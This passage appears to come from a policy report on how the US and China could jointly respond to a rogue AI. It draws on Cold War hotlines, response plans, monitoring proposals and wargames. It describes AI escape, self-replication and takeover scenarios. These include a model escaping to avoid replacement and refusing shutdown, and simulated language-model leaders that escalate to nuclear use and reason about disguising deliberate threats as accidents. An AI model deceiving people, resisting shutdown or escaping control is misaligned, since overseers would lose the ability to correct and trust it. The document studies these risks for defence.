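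On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the restrictions extend to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. The meeting still went ahead, and Bessent treats competition over AI and agreement on its risks as separate. In an emergency, though, Chinese defenders could rent more of these chips abroad quickly only if Washington had already prepared an exception.

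The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump said the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Reports of Bessent's interview contain no news about the incident channel.

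An unwritten understanding leaves each government free to decide later what it covers. If an American military AI disabled a rogue AI's servers in a third country, China could call this a major military action that needed a human's approval. A cloud company that froze accounts under a standing rule would not raise the same question.

In the same interview Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and called America's lead the best defence against them. But OpenAI's agents had carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. A Chinese official who heard the interview could reasonably wonder whether Bessent would believe a warning from Beijing about an American model.

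The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead gives him more room to approve talks with China, though Chan considers a grand bargain very unlikely. The same confidence limits what Trump will share. He told reporters in September that a country in the lead does not open up its work to its rival.

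### The White House Accord

American developers made a separate promise to their own government. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it morally binding.

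Those terms concern how each company governs itself. They could reveal an escape sooner, because an outside auditor has less reason than a manager to let a suspicious test continue. But a company could meet all of them without warning the other five. An auditor that worked for several of the companies could warn the others, as the testing company Irregular could have done in July, if its contracts allowed that. The signatories do not include Amazon or Microsoft, which run two of the largest clouds a rogue AI might use.

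### Hotlines and accident treaties

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed to set up a direct link in June 1963. Using teleprinters instead of telephones gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation. Embassies delivered the coding tapes by hand. Operators sent test messages every hour to detect a broken line before a crisis.

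The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. American carriers sent aircraft towards the scene, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders could check this by watching where they went. A message saying that an AI had acted without orders would be much harder to check.

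A less famous agreement of 1971 is closer to what a joint response to a rogue AI would require. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. The weapon's owner also had to try to make it harmless. The two enemies therefore accepted in advance that either might lose control of a weapon, and that both would benefit if it quickly admitted this.

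The nuclear accident at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 led to a broader treaty. Soviet officials announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation that morning. By September governments had negotiated the treaty, which requires a state to notify others immediately of an accident that could spread significant radiation across its border. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and each party must name a contact point available at all hours. A companion treaty covers help from abroad, including who pays for it and how far the helpers are immune from legal proceedings in the host country.

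The convention sets no penalty for a late notice. It relies partly on other countries being able to detect radiation from an accident, as Sweden did. Copies of an AI running quietly on rented servers might produce no such signal.

A working telephone line is also useless if one side refuses to answer. The American and Chinese militaries set one up in 2008. Immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

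| | What it covers | Who answers | Must a government send notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | Any emergency | Staff on duty at all hours | No |
| 1971 agreement | Incidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon | The hotline's staff, in urgent cases | Yes |
| 1986 convention | Nuclear accidents, other than with weapons, that could affect another country | Named contact points | Yes |
| 2008 military link | Military matters | Defence officials, if they accept the call | No |
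| 2026 AI channel | "Incidents", undefined | Not named in the September texts | Not stated in the September texts |

China was angry and embarrassed about the balloon, and a government whose AI had just attacked its rival might feel the same way. A rule could at least require each side to acknowledge a message within an hour, even if its leaders have not yet decided what to say. That would be much easier for them than a conversation between ministers.

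### Plans for responding

The precedents mostly help governments share information. Researchers have also proposed plans for what should happen next, but the plans differ on whether adversaries take part.

RAND published two relevant studies in 2025. According to Gruetzemacher's summary, the one by Somani and colleagues emphasises preparing organisations and coordinating the many parties to a response. A country can begin this work at home, without an agreement with allies or adversaries. The drastic measures in Vermeer's study of global technical options, such as a high-altitude nuclear explosion, would not need an adversary's help either. But the adversary would have to know about them, because it might mistake such an explosion for the start of a war.

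Gruetzemacher's plan depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. In an accident, such as when trading agents set off runaway trading in one another, disconnecting the systems ends the danger, so he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market falls. An AI trying to escape control will adapt, so officials need a series of increasingly drastic measures and the legal authority to use them.

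| Severity | Measures against a hostile AI | Measures against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| Class 1 | Shutting down networks, denying computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| Class 2 | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns across several countries |

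He also distinguishes containing a threat from eliminating it. A contained AI may leave dormant copies on many devices, so restoring the networks too early could restart the emergency. The 72-hour freeze in the example has this weakness, because a rogue AI that knew the rule could wait until the fourth day. The duty officers would therefore also need authority to renew the freeze.

Gruetzemacher thinks countries can install circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty, and considers international coordination essential when an AI crosses borders. But he leaves geopolitics out of his plan, noting only that governments would have to coordinate or violate each other's sovereignty. The plan therefore depends on adversaries cooperating, and he does not explain how to get them to do so. International action against a hostile AI begins at Class 1 in his plan, but stopping a rogue AI with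 a few hundred copies in America and China would already require it at Class 0, when the AI would be easiest to stop.

Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that leading developers' published safety policies specify when a developer must add safeguards or withhold a model, but do not cover cases such as a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems and then fails to improve itself. Companies also know little about what their competitors would do. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players who wanted to cooperate stopped contributing when they did not know the threshold for catastrophe.

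One proposal is for a public authority to run a registry. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan listing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. For instance, a developer might plan to trace an escaped model through a cloud company's logs, while the cloud company planned to wipe every infected machine immediately. Either plan might work alone, but the wipe would destroy the evidence the developer needed.

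To discourage empty promises, companies could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. In the earlier example where helping costs 10, a defender saves 4 by refusing if its rival helps, and 2 if its rival does not. A bond above 4 would make helping the better choice in both cases, and each defender would expect to lose 12 instead of 16. The authority should hold the money in advance, because a fine collected after the emergency would go unpaid if the rogue won, and would therefore have to exceed 10 to have the same effect.

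Mengesha expects companies to resist, because they like to keep their options open with regulators and competitors. His registry could include rival companies within one country, but he does not explain how hostile states would join. The US government would be very unlikely to file its plans with a Chinese authority. The two governments might still exchange a short list of actions that each promises to take within its own territory.

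*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes reserving the most sensitive work for allies. The essay, written for the Hoover Institution, an American policy institute, covers both attacks by hostile states and loss of control over a misaligned AI. A small coalition, built on the British and American AI safety institutes, would evaluate these dangers and develop countermeasures. Its work would include building models that can do terrible harm, to learn how to recognise and stop them.

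China could take part in scientific discussions and join a wider group of countries that supply AI computing power. Zelikow and colleagues defend this division partly by citing the history of arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear agreement, and only after the worst of their confrontation had passed.

A small coalition of allies could share evidence that none of its members would show China. But if a rogue AI was running in Chinese data centres, China would control the machines where the coalition's countermeasures were needed. The coalition's dangerous models would also look like weapons to Chinese officials, and one of the models might escape. The coalition would do better against a rogue AI if it decided beforehand which findings to give China in an emergency.

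An independent monitor could warn both adversaries and allies. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts for *Signals in the Noise* and proposed an international body that would look for signs of lost control, mostly in public information. The body would be independent of AI developers and of any one country. A capable agent usually has to send its reasoning through one of a few large cloud providers, so *Signals in the Noise* recommends watching traffic to those providers. China might believe a warning from such a body more readily than one from the US Treasury.

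However, Bollinger and colleagues think the monitor would be unlikely to spot an AI copying itself across the internet unless regulators provided access to private data. They also accept that public information alone cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The monitor would therefore need help from the governments whose mistrust it was meant to overcome, at least to warn of a rogue AI.

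### How a rival could misuse the arrangement

One objection to all such plans is that a channel for honest warnings will also carry lies. From 1961 a Soviet intelligence officer, Georgi Bolshakov, carried private messages between Khrushchev and President John F. Kennedy's brother Robert. In 1962 he passed on an assurance that the Soviet Union was sending only defensive weapons to Cuba, while it was secretly shipping nuclear missiles there. A government that had lost control of an AI could similarly claim through such a channel that it had contained the problem.

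False warnings could do harm too. If an American message allowed a Chinese duty officer to freeze accounts, Washington could name the servers of a company it wanted to damage, and Beijing could do the same in return. The governments could limit the harm by capping how many machines can be frozen and for how long. If a freeze costs $1 million and stopping a rogue early saves $500 million, the officer should act on any warning with more than a 0.2% chance of being true. Cheap, reversible steps can therefore make sense even between governments that often lie to each other, but shutting down a national network is harder to justify.

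Spying is harder to prevent. A list of infected servers in China would show Chinese officials which of their networks American agencies can see into. Inspections can also be used for spying. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Chinese officials know that history, and would probably suspect any American team that offered to search their data centres. Local staff could run the search instead, but they could hide what they found.

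The two governments could also start by reporting minor incidents to each other, such as a test agent that reached a foreign website, and checking the reports they receive against their own records. A run of accurate reports would be a reason to trust the next one, but a weak one if the stakes suddenly rose. The Kennedys had found Bolshakov a useful contact for more than a year before he misled them about Cuba, and he may not have known that the message was false.

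## What wargames and written scenarios show

No government has yet had to decide whether a rival's warning about a rogue AI was true. To study how officials would decide, researchers run tabletop exercises, in which people play decision-makers and talk through a crisis. In the exercise closest to this problem, American players said they wanted China's help. In games where China has its own players, agreements are rare and teams often break them.

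### Deciding before the facts are clear

RAND ran the American exercise, called Robot Insurgency, four times in 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts at RAND and other research organisations. They played the president's senior security advisers in a two-hour meeting.

In the first turn, an unknown attacker has taken over vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. The players' plans depended on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They doubted that the United States could prepare to fight China while working closely with it.

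The players also found steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. The United States could take these steps at home, so the main steps that had to wait for attribution were those involving China. Waiting was also risky, because players said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

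In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and had begun taking over factories. All four groups said cooperation with China was now vital and wished the two governments had set up a back channel beforehand. Players also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis.

This supports the view that a common danger unites rivals, but the organisers had removed the hardest problem by telling the players who the attacker was. A real rogue AI that doubled its copies every four hours, as in the earlier example, would run out of machines to infect long before the week was over. Nobody played China, so the game did not test whether China would refuse to help or ask for something in return.

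*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' own government had funded, to carry out cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether this was one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the model's risks, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee it.

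In the second turn, an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards appeared, so pressure on a single company could no longer solve the problem. The officials debated whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. A rogue AI might make officials more willing to share intelligence with adversaries, since it would threaten them all, but it would probably leave even less time to negotiate.

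### Games with rivals at the table

In the game Intelligence Rising, one team plays the United States, another plays China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. The teams choose their actions at the same time and keep some of those actions secret, and a facilitator decides what happens. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, most with 8 to 12 players.

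Companies usually sided with their own government. Companies and governments sometimes combined their cyber defences, but they did so because they expected other teams to steal their AI research, not because they expected a rogue AI to attack. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing the most advanced AI.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build advanced AI jointly. When the facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, usually at least one said it would not. Two states that began negotiating near the end of a game rarely found terms that suited both. In almost every game, the facilitator also offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay over safety concerns, and no team took it.

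Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that good endings almost always require coordination between competitors. They think the chances are best when governments recognise the problem early, build trust over years and sign agreements with strong verification.

The games support the view that rivalry divides the defenders, but they provide little evidence about what the defenders would do after a rogue AI had appeared. Several teams often finish their most advanced AI on the last turn, and each rolls dice to see whether its system is safe. If any system is unsafe, the story ends badly. Suppose three teams each have an 80% chance of a safe system. All three are safe only 51% of the time, so 49% of games end badly, most of them with at least one safe system in place. The designers have ruled out the outcome LeCun is counting on, in which the safe systems stop the unsafe one. Each turn also covers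 about two years, which is far too long to represent a response that has to happen within hours.

The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise in which a player can play the AI system that poses the threat and bargain with the other players. *AI 2027* is a story that drew partly on wargames, but it does not report who played them or what they chose.

Rival American companies have taken part in security exercises at the US government's invitation. In June 2024 CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, held an exercise about an AI security incident with more than 50 experts from government and industry, including staff from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. It held a second that September, about an incident affecting the financial sector, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information voluntarily. The exercises let people from competing companies meet before an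 emergency. Knowing each other beforehand had helped the group that fought the Conficker worm. The playbook describes what companies should share, but it does not record what each was willing to give up during the exercises.

### Language models as national leaders

Leaders of rival states facing a rogue AI might each ask an AI system for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models behave as national leaders by having three of them lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises, lasting 329 turns in total. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all older than the leading developers' current models. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which did not have to match its announcement. Both sides moved at once.

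In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or preparations. Claude used smaller, tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because of the simulation's random accidents.

The options included eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, though models that were losing sometimes reduced their attacks. An adviser that behaved this way could seriously obstruct a joint response, because admitting that an AI has escaped and opening servers to a rival's inspectors are both concessions.

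The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. These accidents resemble the attribution problem because only the affected model could tell that they had happened, much as only China might know that nobody in Beijing had ordered an attack. In several games, Claude reasoned that because its rival could not tell an accident from a decision, it might be able to pass off a deliberate nuclear threat as an accident. A government whose adviser reasoned this way might find it even harder to convince others of its innocence later.

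GPT-5.2 also escalated more often under a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had one and in 17% of those that didn't. A rogue AI that was spreading quickly would also impose a deadline. However, Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

When Claude played against itself, the two copies were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and one had won by the seventh. This is only one game, but it is a reason not to assume that two governments would cooperate just because they consult the same model. Unlike the cooperating programs in Tennenholtz's theory, which can read each other's text, these copies could see only each other's announcements and past moves.

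These results don't show how the models would advise states with a common enemy. The scenarios had only two sides, set them against each other, and gave neither a way to win by cooperating against a third party. In the shared-catastrophe games of Huynh and colleagues, language models contributed generously, so the same kind of system can look reckless or public-spirited depending on the game. Payne also cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models responded more aggressively than human experts to a US–China crisis, but their responses depended heavily on how the researchers described the crisis.

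League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a similar wargame between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. The cause could be the models' training or the way a game describes the leaders' roles. If the role descriptions are the cause, a government might get calmer advice from an AI adviser just by changing its instructions. It would still be wise to test the adviser on a rogue AI crisis, with and without a deadline, before relying on it.

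### The Rogue Replication scenario

A written scenario has no players, so its author decides what everyone does. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) modifies the AI 2027 scenario so that large numbers of AI systems copy themselves across the internet from mid-2026. The copying begins when a developer publishes the weights of a capable model. Some people run it carelessly, and others deliberately release it with money and instructions to multiply.

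By November 2026, the story has about 100,000 rogue AIs. About 70% are trying to earn money and only 3% have destructive goals. Many of the rogues still follow instructions from whoever released them, although nobody can reliably stop them. Nobody has reported anything like this in the real November 2026.

The rival states fail to cooperate from the start. American AI systems help America's allies fight the rogues, and Chinese systems help China's partners. The states also add to the problem, because 20% of the rogues are cyberwarfare agents that began with state resources. A government that helped remove every rogue would be destroying its own weapons too.

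In one scenario, China steals Agent-2, the leading American company's model, in February 2027. Washington responds by releasing copies of Agent-2 to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, and China releases more agents. Someone at a cloud company notices that Agent-2 is renting the company's machines. Reporting this would probably mean losing the machines without compensation, so the weights end up for sale on the dark web. By April there are about a million rogue AIs. A fund to compensate cloud companies might have changed the decision not to report, even without an agreement between the two governments.

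In *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, also by Ånestrand, the two governments begin to work together only after Agent-4, a much more capable and misaligned system, escapes. It escapes in October 2027, when it discovers plans to replace it with a safer system. The threat leads to a treaty, and the world settles into two politically balanced halves supervised by a superintelligent AI.

Cooperation therefore comes more than a year after the first rogues, when one of them is dangerous enough to frighten both governments. Balance-of-threat theory would predict this, and the delay resembles the one before Britain and the Soviet Union allied in 1941. The story is hopeful mainly because Agent-4 has not won by then. One reader objected that the early rogues would put more effort into recruiting loyal human followers. Ånestrand replied that models of that size need so much computing power that no more than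 a few million copies could run.

The AI Futures Project story in which misaligned American and Chinese systems merge starts with a similar event, Agent-4's refusal to be shut down. Its writers also assumed that AI systems are better at manipulating people. So two thoughtful stories can start with the same kind of rogue AI and lead to different outcomes, depending on whether it unites the two countries or finds a partner in one of them. These stories help identify steps where a joint defence could fail, such as the cloud company's decision, but they cannot show how likely each step is.

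### How much the games can prove

The exercises with human players leave large gaps, as do the simulations with language models:

| Exercise | Games | Players | Rogue AI to fight? | Who played China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2025 | 4 | US officials and analysts | Yes | Nobody |
| Intelligence Rising, 2020–24 | 43 | Mostly people with some knowledge of AI | No | Other participants |
| CISA, 2024 | 2 | Government and company experts | No | Nobody |
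| Shamir and colleagues, 2026 | 3 | German, Dutch and French officials | No | Nobody |
| Payne, 2026 | 21 | Language models | No | Nobody, as the states were fictional |

The samples are small. All four of RAND's groups called cooperation with China vital, but if only 47% of such groups held that view, four in a row would still express it about 5% of the time. Claude led a state 14 times in Payne's simulation and never began a full-scale nuclear war. A model with a 19% chance of beginning one each time would still have about a 5% chance of beginning none in 14.

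Intelligence Rising has more games, but they are not independent. The same three people designed the game, ran the sessions and wrote the paper, and they list this as a limitation. They completed the game's record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so some of their conclusions rest on memory. They also chose the dice rolls and decided which actions would succeed, and a different facilitator might have allowed a joint safety project to work.

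Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the China teams were usually more consistent and responsible than the US teams. This could reflect a real difference between the two political systems, or it could reflect how Western players imagine Chinese leaders. About half of the games took place in Britain, eight were played online, and none of the rest took place in China. The facilitators also noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other, so the players' portrayals of Chinese leaders deserve caution.

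An AI system could play the missing country. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game that tested whether an AI system could credibly imitate a state. Defence attachés from NATO countries played against it in an Arctic crisis. Using AI players would make it easier to run many games. But a simulated China would respond to an American warning according to its designers' assumptions about China, and the exercise is supposed to test those assumptions.

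People may also be braver or more generous in a game than in real life. A player who offers to show China an American detection method reveals no actual method and will not have to defend the decision to Congress.

### The exercise that would test a joint response

No published exercise appears to have put American officials, Chinese officials and rival developers into the same rogue AI crisis. The best test would give each group a separate room and its own orders, secrets and score. Each team would have an AI system that follows the team's instructions and can contact the other teams' systems only with permission. Cloud companies would need their own players, since they could cut off machines that no government controls. Gruetzemacher lists five things that an out-of-control AI needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. Dividing these among the teams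 would prevent any team from winning alone.

Another team would play the rogue AI. Unlike RAND's silent agents or a roll of the dice, it could hide, forge messages and offer any defender a separate deal. The defenders would not know whether they faced a rogue, because several games would open with identical evidence but the attacker would sometimes be a rogue AI, sometimes a state and sometimes a company's malfunctioning agents. The organisers could then see how often the teams helped each other when they should have, and how often they retaliated against the wrong party.

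The game clock should run in hours, and the organisers should record when each team first suspected a rogue, when it told a rival, and when the rival acted. They could also run some games with an incident channel and an agreed 72-hour freeze, and others without them. If these arrangements raised the share of successful joint responses from 30% to 70%, about 20 rogue AI games with them and 20 without would probably be enough to detect the difference. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising ran 43 games in under four years, so about 40 games is feasible, though not with senior officials playing every role.

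Both governments would worry about revealing how they detect attacks and who can authorise a response. Using invented networks and procedures would reduce that risk but make the exercise somewhat less realistic. The duty officers who will answer the new American–Chinese channel could begin with a much smaller exercise, in which one side sends a practice warning about a fictional escaped model without telling the other in advance when it will come.
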